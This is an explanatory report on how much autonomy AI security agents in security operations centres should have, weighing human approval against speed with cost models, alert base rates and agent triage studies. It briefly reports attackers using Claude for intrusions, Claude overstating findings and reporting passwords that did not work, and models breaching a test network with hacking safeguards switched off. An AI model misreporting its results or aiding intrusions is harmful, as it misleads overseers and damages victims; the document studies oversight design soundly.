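# Human approval and autonomy in AI security agents: where people should set the rules

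## What security agents decide and where a person can take part

An AI security agent is software that investigates signs of an attack on an organisation's computers, chooses defensive steps itself and has the tools to carry them out. It can cut a computer off from the network, lock a user's account, block traffic or patch a program. Current agents pair a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools for reading logs and issuing commands. The model plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts the plan.

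People disagree about how much an AI security agent should do on its own. Some want a person to approve each consequential action before it happens. Others want people to write limits and decision rules in advance and let the agent act within them. Part of the disagreement is real, and part comes from loose use of terms. "Human oversight" can mean several different jobs, and companies call very different products "autonomous".

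These agents usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. When detection software detects something suspicious, it sends the team an alert, and an analyst investigates and closes the ticket for that alert. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students worked as analysts in a SOC, and the researchers then gave the other analysts an AI companion for the last four months of the fieldwork. A human analyst still had to close each ticket and answer for the decision, even if the AI had supplied wrong information.

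### One night on a file server

In a hypothetical case, thousands of files on a company's server start changing names at 2 a.m. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the owner cannot read them and leaves a demand for payment, often renames each file as it goes. The IT department may also rename files to fit new storage when it moves them overnight in an approved data migration. The detection software raises an alert because the rate of renaming is abnormal, but it cannot distinguish between the two causes.

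The next step is triage, which means judging whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. The agent decides what to check, such as which account is running the renaming process, where that account logged in from, whether a renamed file still opens, and whether the IT calendar lists a migration for tonight. None of these checks disturbs the server, so few people would want to approve them. But the agent also decides when it has seen enough, and it may then close the alert as a false positive, an alert about harmless activity. If the activity was in fact ransomware, closing the alert is the most harmful decision the agent can make that night, even though the record would show that it took no action.

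Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. The agent could suspend the renaming process, which is the mildest step but leaves an intruder free to start another. It could lock the account, which blocks it on every machine, including any where it was being used for legitimate work. Or it could isolate the server, which cuts off access to the files for both the intruder and the night shift. If the renaming was part of the migration, isolation would leave the files half moved and unavailable when the company opens, but if it was ransomware, more files are lost with each minute of delay.

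*AgentSOC* (2026), a research design for SOC agents, includes a module that ranks defensive actions by a composite score of containment effectiveness, business impact and execution cost. The score needs weights, so the company should decide, for example, how many lost files are as bad as an hour of a stopped warehouse. If nobody there decides, the default weights will apply.

Repair also involves decisions. A person or an agent has to remove the malicious software, pick a backup to restore, close the hole that let the intruder in, and reconnect the server. The backup has to predate the encryption of the files but be recent enough to avoid losing a day's work. An agent with the right tools could do all of this before anyone wakes up.

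### Playbooks and agents

Long before language models, companies automated parts of this work with playbooks, which are sequences of response steps written in advance that run the same way each time. For example, a playbook might isolate a server and page the analyst on call whenever more than 500 files are renamed within a minute. It would do this even on the night of a migration. An agent might find the migration in the calendar, determine that it covers a different folder, open one of the renamed files, and suspend a single process instead of isolating the server.

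*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes the distinction between automation and autonomy from robotics. An assembly-line robot that repeats one weld thousands of times is automated, while a system that adapts to situations its designers never explicitly programmed is autonomous. Adapting has a drawback, because an agent can make mistakes that people could not have foreseen by reading a playbook.

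Mayoral-Vilches also claims that many products sold as autonomous rely on people whom the advertising leaves out. The main example is XBOW, a tool that hunts for exploitable flaws and that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. XBOW's maker advertised it as fully autonomous and needing no human input, but the maker's own security team reviewed the tool's 1,060 findings before submitting any. Mayoral-Vilches has a stake in the matter because Alias Robotics, the author's employer, makes a rival framework called CAI, but XBOW's maker itself admits to the human review. The case shows how loosely a seller can use the word "autonomous", but it doesn't show how defensive products run, because XBOW tests systems by attacking them.

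Security agents can sometimes work without a hidden human reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The rules prohibited human interaction, so nobody checked the systems' answers before they were submitted. The systems still found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Mistakes do less harm in a contest, though, because there are no customers to cut off.

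Mayoral-Vilches also warns that buyers who believe the label may reduce human oversight just when they need it. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy with robots that failed in situations they weren't programmed for, not on evidence about security teams.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person's role when an agent acts describes the agent better than the word "autonomous" does. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action and cannot take it until a person approves. For example, it pages the on-call analyst for approval to isolate a file server, which stays connected until the analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. The agent disconnects the server, and an analyst sees this and can reconnect it. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all,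 perhaps from a log the next morning.

A human is on the loop only when someone is available to supervise the agent. If the only analyst on shift is busy with another incident, the human is out of the loop in practice, even if the company has documented the arrangement as on the loop.

Mayoral-Vilches uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for any point where a person holds a veto, even a later review. The narrower sense is more useful for the file server because it distinguishes an agent that must wait for approval at 3 a.m. from one that isolates the server immediately and has its decision reviewed the next morning.

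These descriptions also fit single actions better than whole products. The same agent can read logs unsupervised, lock an account while an analyst watches, and wait for permission before isolating a server. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another research system, works roughly this way. Its agent may take reversible containment measures once a second AI component, the Critic Agent, validates them, but irreversible changes to the network must wait for a human operator.

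Someone also decided, weeks earlier, what the agent may do at all. That included choosing the rate of file renaming that sets off the alert, and letting the agent lock employees' accounts but not the account that runs the backups. Ghanem distinguishes this work from approving actions and describes three human roles. An operator approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor tunes the agent's limits within company policy, watches it run and can halt it. An accountable owner decides which kinds of action the agent may run and how autonomously, and answers for the outcome.

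People can set rules for an agent whether they are in, on, or out of the loop. When a person is in the loop, the rules determine which actions need approval. When a person is on the loop, the rules limit what the agent may do while the analyst watches. When people are out of the loop, the rules are the only human control until someone reads the log. Approving actions one by one and setting rules in advance can therefore be combined, since a requirement to ask before isolating a server is itself a rule set in advance. The disagreement is over how many actions should require approval.

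People have to set rules for agents that ask permission, as well as for highly autonomous ones. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to Alias Robotics' CAI framework, however, uses the word "agency" only when people configure an AI to perform future security tasks independently. Alias Robotics licenses CAI for commercial use, so independent operation is part of what it sells.

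### A scale with five levels

Ghanem combines the positions and roles in a scale from L0 to L4. The last column of the table below applies the scale to the file server.

| Level | What the machine and people do | Human role | The server at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person performs the action; the machine may supply information | Operator | An analyst reads the logs and isolates the server |
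| L1, advisory | The machine proposes; a person decides and acts | Operator | The agent recommends isolation; the analyst carries it out |
| L2, approved autonomy (in the loop) | The machine prepares each action and executes it after a person's informed approval | Operator; the supervisor sets what requires approval | The agent prepares the isolation and waits |
| L3, bounded autonomy (on the loop) | The machine acts alone within limits set in advance, on reversible actions of bounded consequence; a person can veto or halt in real time and audits a sample afterwards | Supervisor; the accountable owner sets the limits | The agent isolates the server; an analyst can reconnect it |
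| L4, full autonomy (out of the loop) | The machine acts; people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Accountable owner only | The agent isolates the server; staff find out in the morning |

The table's bottom right cell shows what L4 would mean for the server, but it is not a recommendation. Ghanem reserves L4 for work such as adding background to alerts and removing duplicates, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

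At both L1 and L2, a person makes the decision, and the levels differ in who carries it out. The large step is from L2 to L3, where a person sets the limits instead of deciding each case. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight come down to whether people mean L2 or L3. That seems right, and it explains why two people can both say they support oversight but disagree about whether the agent may act on the server. Ghanem offers the scale as a proposal, reports no experiment, and has not tested whether organisations that use it make better decisions.

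An influential early scale by Sheridan and Verplank arranged automation in ten levels along a single line, on which more automation always meant less human control. Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can use this framework to decide how far to automate each function, and can automate one heavily and another hardly at all.

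Ghanem keeps only choosing an action and carrying it out. This makes the scale simpler, but it leaves out decisions the agent makes earlier, as the file server example shows. Under L2 the agent waits for permission to isolate the server. By then it has already picked which logs to read, skipped others, and formed a view of what they mean, all without approval. The analyst who answers the page at ten past two sees the incident largely through the agent's selection. Parasuraman and colleagues raised a related concern in 2000, that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

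### How much autonomy builders allow now

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest count of how researchers design these systems, based on a review of 274 papers on AI agents and security. It grades systems by the authority each design grants, regardless of what the underlying model can do. Its four levels are numbered differently from Ghanem's. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, Level 1 systems assist a human operator, Level 2 systems carry out parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from start to finish with minimal or no human intervention. The survey then compares 47 offensive systems, which probe for weaknesses, with 35 defensive ones, leaving out systems that serve both purposes.

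| Level in the survey | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, recommends only | 0 | 5 |
| 1, assists an operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2, needs approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3, works end to end | 39 | 5 |

Shahriar and colleagues conclude from these counts that 85.7% of defensive systems keep some form of approval gate, compared with 17.0% of offensive ones. These percentages are less informative than they appear, because the survey treats every system below Level 3 as having a gate. The 85.7% is therefore just the share of defensive systems below Level 3, which number 30. Five of those 30 only make recommendations and take no action that anyone could approve. Only Level 2 includes approval in its definition, and ten defensive systems are at that level.

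Still, 83% of the offensive systems work end to end, compared with 14% of the defensive ones, and that gap is hard to dismiss. Shahriar and colleagues attribute it to deliberate restraint, because actions such as quarantining a machine can disrupt an organisation's operations. The setting probably matters too. They report that offensive agents often run in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. Mistakes there don't disrupt anyone's work, so designers have little reason to add an approval step.

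The survey offers only a few cases on the narrower question of whether an agent may isolate a server. It includes 27 papers with detection systems and six with response systems. Grading a tool's autonomy also involves judgement. Shahriar and colleagues cite PentestGPT, a tool for testing defences, as an example of the move toward fully autonomous execution. Mayoral-Vilches places it among tools where the AI suggests actions and a human carries out every one, and Ghanem also describes it as a human-in-the-loop tool.

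All of these systems come from research papers, and a prototype's design is weak evidence of what a company enables in its own SOC. The *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) covers practice and has a published method. SANS, which trains security staff, surveyed 444 respondents, most often in cybersecurity firms, banking and finance, technology and government. SOC analysts were the largest group. Christopher Crowley, the report's author, writes that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools and only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow. Most respondents used AI individually, without organisational structure or consistent validation of its output.

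That figure covers both analysts who paste logs into a chatbot and agents that can lock accounts, so it doesn't measure how many agents act without approval. It is still relevant to rule-setting, because a SOC that has not settled where AI fits into its work is unlikely to have written down what an agent may do to a file server at night.

A separate SANS survey covers autonomy more directly. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 39% of practitioners said they used AI for automated incident response. But among those whose organisations were using AI for security, only 7% described the deployment as fully autonomous, with "very little oversight". Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI agents to SOCs. The answers are also self-reported, and "very little oversight" could mean an analyst glancing at a screen or no analyst at all.

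## The argument from speed: does approval come too late?

Few of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey called their organisation's security AI fully autonomous. People who want more autonomy mostly argue from speed. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks now move faster than people can review a response.
2. The damage an attacker does while an agent waits for approval exceeds the damage the agent does through wrong actions.
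3. Agents judge well enough to make the decision.
4. So agents should act without approval.

Different people supply different parts of the argument from speed, and many of them sell something that would benefit from its conclusion. CrowdStrike sells software that detects and responds to attacks, and its executives supply many of the figures on how fast attacks move. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports that Microsoft, which also sells security software, advises defenders to invest in AI to match attackers' speed and scale. That advice doesn't extend to dropping approval. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, does argue for dropping it, under a subtitle that calls for taking AI "off the leash".

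Darktrace, which sells a product that can block traffic by itself, describes a case of the kind of delay that worries people who make the argument from speed. A customer ran the product in "human confirmation mode", so it could block nothing until a person agreed. Malware called XorDDoS got onto a device on the customer's network, probably early in the morning before staff were online, and someone quarantined the device by hand a few hours later. Darktrace writes that without the confirmation mode its product would have prevented the attack entirely. Nobody can check that claim, and we can't tell from one case how often the same setting prevents mistaken blocks for other customers.

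Some of those people have nothing to sell. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), writing from the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, say that defenders must now react to attacks running at the speed of a language model's output. Most of their paper is about how far people's means of controlling agents lag behind what the agents can do, and they don't conclude that agents should go unsupervised. The British government is also spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, wants the network to work at "machine speed".

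### How fast attacks move

The best-known measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another on the same network. Containment is easiest before that move, while the intruder holds only one machine. When CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, the average was 1 hour 58 minutes. Its 2025 report put the average at 48 minutes. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions during 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

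Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, sets this beside clocks that other companies use:

| What the clock measures | Time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to second, average criminal intrusion in 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First machine to second, fastest case | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks |
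| Handover of access from one criminal group to another, median in 2025 | 22 seconds | Mandiant, part of Google |
| A complete attack by an AI agent on a decoy system, July 2026 | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon |

Several of these figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, now describes the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools". The 22-second handover took hours in 2022, but Mandiant attributes part of the change to the first group installing the second group's malware in advance, which is better planning rather than faster hacking. Each company also times only the intrusions it sees. Unit 42's fastest thefts took 72 minutes, while SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes a CrowdStrike case in which data started leaving within four minutes.

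Cases in which investigators saw agents at work are more useful. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, security controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and 29 seconds later it had switched to another method. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts. Unit 42 investigated a different intrusion, which relied on mostly familiar methods and which agents helped to finish in under ten hours. Palo Alto Networks estimated that people would have needed about two weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026).

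Attacks have sped up, partly because of AI. But the premise compares the speed of attacks with the speed of human review, and the table has no review times. If the breakout time is 29 minutes and an agent investigates an alert in two or three, an analyst on shift has more than twenty minutes to answer, whereas nobody could answer in time if the breakout time is 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told a conference in September 2026 that "there's no gap left to measure", which is hard to reconcile with the company's own latest average.

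One victim, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), did publish its response times. On September 21, 2026, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in the ticketing system of DIVD, a volunteer group that finds and reports software flaws, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that an agent had full control of the server within seconds. DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it.

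The DIVD volunteers spent those 28 hours assembling in person and working out a containment plan, not waiting for approval. An agent that had the plan ready after half an hour and then phoned one volunteer for permission would probably have saved most of that time. Much of the gain in speed that sellers credit to autonomy comes from automating the investigation, which a company can do while still requiring approval. DIVD is not a staffed SOC, though, and a company with analysts working all night has less time to save.

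People are also slow to set rules in advance. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, contrasts a three-hour attack with the weeks that British government bodies need to put a new detection rule into service, because a change board must approve it. Removing approval from an agent's individual actions wouldn't shorten that wait. Anyone who hopes to replace approvals with rules faces this problem, since the rules also have to keep up with attackers.

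### Where the attackers kept people

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a group using Claude to break into organisations around the world. In an account published that November, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first autonomous cyber attack, but Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and listed decisions that the attackers kept for themselves. A person approved the move from scouting a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take.

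These spies had a human review the steps with the largest consequences, and this didn't slow them down much. In the phase where Claude built and tested an attack on a weakness it had found, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human review took two to ten minutes, so the review added at most a sixth to the time.

The attackers had a person check Claude's work, which weakens the campaign as evidence that approval is too slow for modern attacks. But it doesn't show that defenders can wait for approval too. The attackers chose when to act and had someone at the keyboard, and their situation didn't get worse while that person read. A defender's request may arrive at 3 a.m., during an attack that does more damage every minute. The attackers also had a reason to check that had little to do with caution: Claude sometimes overstated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work.

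Some newer attackers leave more of these decisions to AI. In the Argentine campaign, one Claude agent chose the next task and another carried it out. According to Coker, Microsoft sees attackers beginning to move to fully autonomous attacks and cites JadePuffer, a July 2026 campaign, as its example. But attacks can be fast even with a person involved. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, discusses a November 2025 intrusion in which the attacker gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. It judges that the attacker was probably a person at a keyboard, helped by AI models.

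### More attacks as well as faster ones

For much of 2026, there was good reason to doubt that any of this had changed the average defender's situation. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that AI would transform cyber operations within months. On September 22, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but that attacks had not risen comparably. At the start of November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered, although the NCSC expected one.

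That evidence is now out of date. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. The agency attributes the rise to attackers adopting ready-made frameworks for running hacking agents and pairing them with cheap models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One of these frameworks, Artex, took over an outdated server in a Dutch government laboratory in 35 minutes for €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). CrowdStrike had by then counted three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half.

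Most attackers still seem to do the work themselves. Rapid7, which sells a monitoring service, found that people run most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt agents. This is consistent with the NCSC's marked rise, since a number can grow quickly from a low base and still be small.

Then on December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both OpenAI models broke through it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, never did. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), asking organisations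 to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success at 5 hours 18 minutes and its median cost at $168. No security team was watching the network, so the test didn't measure whether defenders would have caught the model. The NCSC thinks they would probably detect such attacks, and it said in November that current attack frameworks are noisy. Attackers may learn to be quieter, but if defenders can detect them, an attack on a well-defended network gives a person several hours to answer a page, while an attack on a neglected server may be over in half an hour.

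A growing number of attacks also delays approval, an effect that breakout time doesn't measure. One analyst can consider one request in five minutes, but not forty. When attacks cost $168 or €2 each, approval may come too late more because of the queue than because of the speed of any single attack.

### What waiting costs

Suppose approval does come late. It doesn't follow that the agent should have acted, because that depends on what a mistake would have cost. Some algebra helps here. Let

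- p be the chance that the attack is real,
- L the extra loss from waiting for a reviewer when it is real,
- F the cost of a wrong action, one taken against harmless activity,
- r the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops, and
- c the cost of the review itself.

Assume for now that reviewers never reject a correct action. An agent that acts at once makes a mistake only when the activity is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it asks first, the company loses L whenever the attack is real, still pays for the mistakes that the reviewer misses, and pays for the review. That comes to pL + (1 − p)(1 − r)F + c. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

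pL + c > (1 − p)rF

The left side is what asking costs, and the right side is what asking saves by preventing mistakes.

Suppose an AI agent might isolate either an employee's laptop or the server that handles customers' payments. The figures here are invented. For either machine, waiting for approval costs $200,000 if the attack is real, the chance of a real attack is 20%, and a free review stops 80% of wrong actions. Wrongly isolating the laptop costs $500 in lost work, and wrongly isolating the server costs $1 million.

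| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action (F) | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of asking (pL + c) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected saving from asking ((1 − p)rF) | $320 | $640,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Ask first |
| Chance of a real attack at which the two choices cost the same | 0.2% | 80% |

The evidence, the threat and the agent are the same in both columns, and only the harm a mistake would do differs. Waiting does more damage than a wrong action on the laptop, but not on the payment server. The argument from speed therefore supports letting agents isolate laptops without approval, but not a general conclusion that they should act without it.

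The cost of review rarely changes whether the agent should ask when this much is at stake, but it matters for small, frequent decisions. If the chance of a real attack on the laptop were only 0.1%, asking would cost $200 in expected delay and save about $400 in mistakes, so the agent should ask. If asking also meant waking an analyst at a cost of $250, the total would rise to $450, and the agent should act without asking.

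### What the formula leaves out

The loss from waiting for approval depends on how quickly the attack does damage and how long the reviewer takes. Suppose ransomware on a file server destroys $4,000 worth of files a minute until all $200,000 worth are gone, and the agent needs one minute to investigate. Waiting five more minutes for a reviewer then costs the company another $20,000, while waiting an hour costs it another $196,000. Using a loss of $20,000 in the formula raises the payment server's break-even chance from 80% to about 98%. A company can therefore reduce the loss from waiting by paying someone to be awake to review requests.

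Past a certain point, faster attacks weaken the case for acting without approval, because the damage is done before even the agent can respond. If the ransomware ran a hundred times faster, all the files would be gone after 30 seconds. The agent would finish its investigation half a minute too late, and waiting for approval would lose no more files. DIVD's attackers controlled the ticketing server long before anyone detected them, so prompt action could only have limited what they did next.

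The formula also compares only acting at once and asking first, leaving out other choices such as doing nothing. Isolating the payment server stops payments even when the attack is real. The formula could ignore the cost of that justified outage only because acting and asking both incur it, whereas doing nothing avoids it. With the same figures and a cost of $1 million per outage, acting at once costs $1 million. On average, asking costs $400,000 and doing nothing costs 20% of whatever an uncontained attack would destroy. Doing nothing is therefore the cheapest choice unless the attack would destroy more than $2 million. An agent or reviewer who assumes that every alert demands a response will miss this option.

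The agent can also take a minor step while asking for approval to take a more disruptive one. It might suspend a single suspicious process on the payment server, then page an analyst about isolating the server. If the suspension holds for ten minutes, the analyst's delay does much less harm.

Reviewers sometimes reject a correct action, so asking for approval costs more than the formula assumes. The formula also doesn't account for one error being repeated across many machines. It treats each laptop as a separate decision, and the result is to act every time. An agent that misreads a harmless software update as an attack could isolate 2,000 laptops within minutes. At $500 each, that would cost $1 million, as much as wrongly isolating the payment server.

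Without a reviewer, the agent must also estimate the chance that an attack is real. That estimate depends on the premise that the agent has good judgement, and the speed of attackers is not evidence for that premise. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, points out that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal. In Martin's report, Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", even though the NCSC is building Cyber Shield. Dotterrer and colleagues add that most current defensive agents choose containment steps quickly but struggle with unfamiliar networks.

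How much an error of judgement matters again depends on the machine. Suppose the agent puts the chance of an attack at 90% when it is really 60%. It isolates the payment server because 90% is above the break-even of 80%, and the company's expected loss is $200,000 higher than if the agent had asked. On the laptop the same error makes no difference, because both figures are far above the break-even of 0.2%.

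## The argument from harm: defensive actions that damage the systems they protect

An agent that isolates the wrong server causes damage, sometimes more than the attack would have. Dave Chismon bases his case for human approval on this risk in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He has no product to sell, and the NCSC is building defensive agents for Cyber Shield, so it's hard to attribute his argument to a general dislike of automation.

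### Chismon's argument

Chismon repeats security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit exists for a flaw, while a defender may have to decide whether closing the flaw is worth stopping payments for an hour, and the sales department may disagree.

The argument starts from the difficulty of telling whether a defensive action worked. If a company isolates a server and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one. An automated system then lacks the feedback it needs to decide whether to continue, undo its action or try something else. The problem is worse for containment than for repair, because engineers can rerun an exploit on a patched program to see whether it still works. Shahriar and colleagues found that research on defensive agents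 is concentrated in detection and repair, where feedback is quick and easy to check.

Defenders also act on live systems. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a defender's bad patch can take down the VPN that staff use to connect from home, and a bad firewall rule can break part of the business. Martin reports Chismon's view that some directors would see an outage caused by the company's own defenders as much like one caused by an attacker, except that the board can reprimand the defenders.

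The chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has a similar worry. In an August letter quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the chair warned that faster patching could itself cause disruption if firms can't adapt how they test changes and recover from them. The NCSC's December advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours leaves less time for that testing.

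Chismon concludes from this that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. That goes slightly further than the premises support. They justify care with actions that can do as much harm as an attack, and wrongly isolating one laptop isn't such an action. Chismon's own advice allows for this difference by suggesting that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judge automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. If actions differ in these respects, the need for approval should differ too. Weighing an action is also separate from answering for it, since a manager can answer for a rule without having weighed every action the agent took under it. The conclusion also assumes that a person's judgement is better than the agent's, which the premises don't establish.

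Chismon's colleague Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, sounds more enthusiastic. Computer Weekly reports that Haigh envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". Haigh is describing an aim, and is probably talking about a later date than Chismon, who says that agentic defence isn't ready to be relied on yet and that nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough. How soon it will be ready depends partly on how often agents are wrong.

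### Why rare attacks make errors common

Suppose a company's systems record 10,000 events in a day, and 10 of them belong to attacks. A detector flags 99% of the attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it produces about 110 alerts a day, 9.9 for attack events and 99.9 for harmless ones. Only about 9% of the alerts are real.

More generally, let b be the share of events that are attacks, t the share of attacks the detector catches and f the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

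bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate, f, than on the detection rate, t. If a detector caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless events, only 9% of its alerts would be real. Lowering f to 0.1% would raise that share to 50%.

If an agent acts on every alert, the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 9%, is the chance of a real attack in the earlier cost comparison. This is far above the 0.2% at which isolating the laptop at once became worthwhile, but far below the 80% for the payment server. For 80% of alerts to be real attacks, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 4,000 harmless events.

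An agent that investigates alerts before acting can do better. If it confirms 95% of the real alerts and clears 95% of the false ones, 9.4 attacks and 5 harmless events remain, so about 65% of what it would act on is real. That is much better, but still not enough for the payment server. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Harmless activity strange enough to trigger the detector may well fool the agent too.

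Real attacks can be rarer than in this example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. Its nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, so a bank's figures would differ.

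The other alerts weren't all mistakes, since at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Since 2020 the centre has let a router handle some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the address behind them. That seems sensible, because blocking an outside address rarely does much harm, whereas isolating the machine that the attacker failed to break into would harm the victim. Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the detection rule correctly matched something suspicious that the organisation had a good reason for, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. An agent can't work out that reason from the alert, so somebody has to have written it down where the agent can find it.

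Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, work through a hypothetical case much like the file server at 2 a.m., in which the agent isolates the server even though the renaming was part of the migration. They trace the error largely to the company, which hadn't given the agent its schedule of changes. A more intelligent model wouldn't have helped much without that schedule.

### How well agents judge alerts

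*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on alert triage by replaying four days of recorded company logs, which included a multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. Each agent received one alert at a time and chose its own searches before dismissing the alert or escalating it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

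The researchers began with five common agent designs, all running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three searches and gave a verdict. The more elaborate ones searched step by step, took a majority vote over three investigations, reviewed their own verdicts, or generated and answered checking questions. The simplest design did best but still dismissed 40% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70%.

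Many of the mistakes came from empty searches. The step-by-step design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place. Self-review made matters worse in one design, where it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. Four of the five designs also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Dismissals should require more evidence, since nobody may ever look at a dismissed alert again.

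Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system to fix these faults. It treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence and requires a fuller investigation before an alert is dismissed. A second agent challenges the first one's verdict without seeing its reasoning, and a third decides between them. With the same model, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. In one case, the first agent attributed seven mail logins within three minutes to an intruder's script. The second pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the third closed the alert.

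The 3.1% is less impressive than it looks because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this sample came from two detection rules, both about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules and no others, without investigating any, would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated none. The researchers had also tuned their design's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording with different attacks, which is better evidence, the design missed one of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two harmless ones.

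The share of escalations that are correct also depends on how many alerts come from attacks. In the main test, about 18% did, and 95% of the improved design's escalations were correct. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, as at the supercomputing centre, the same error rates would make fewer than 1% of its escalations correct. An analyst can tolerate some unnecessary escalations, but an agent that isolated a machine each time would keep disrupting machines that were not under attack.

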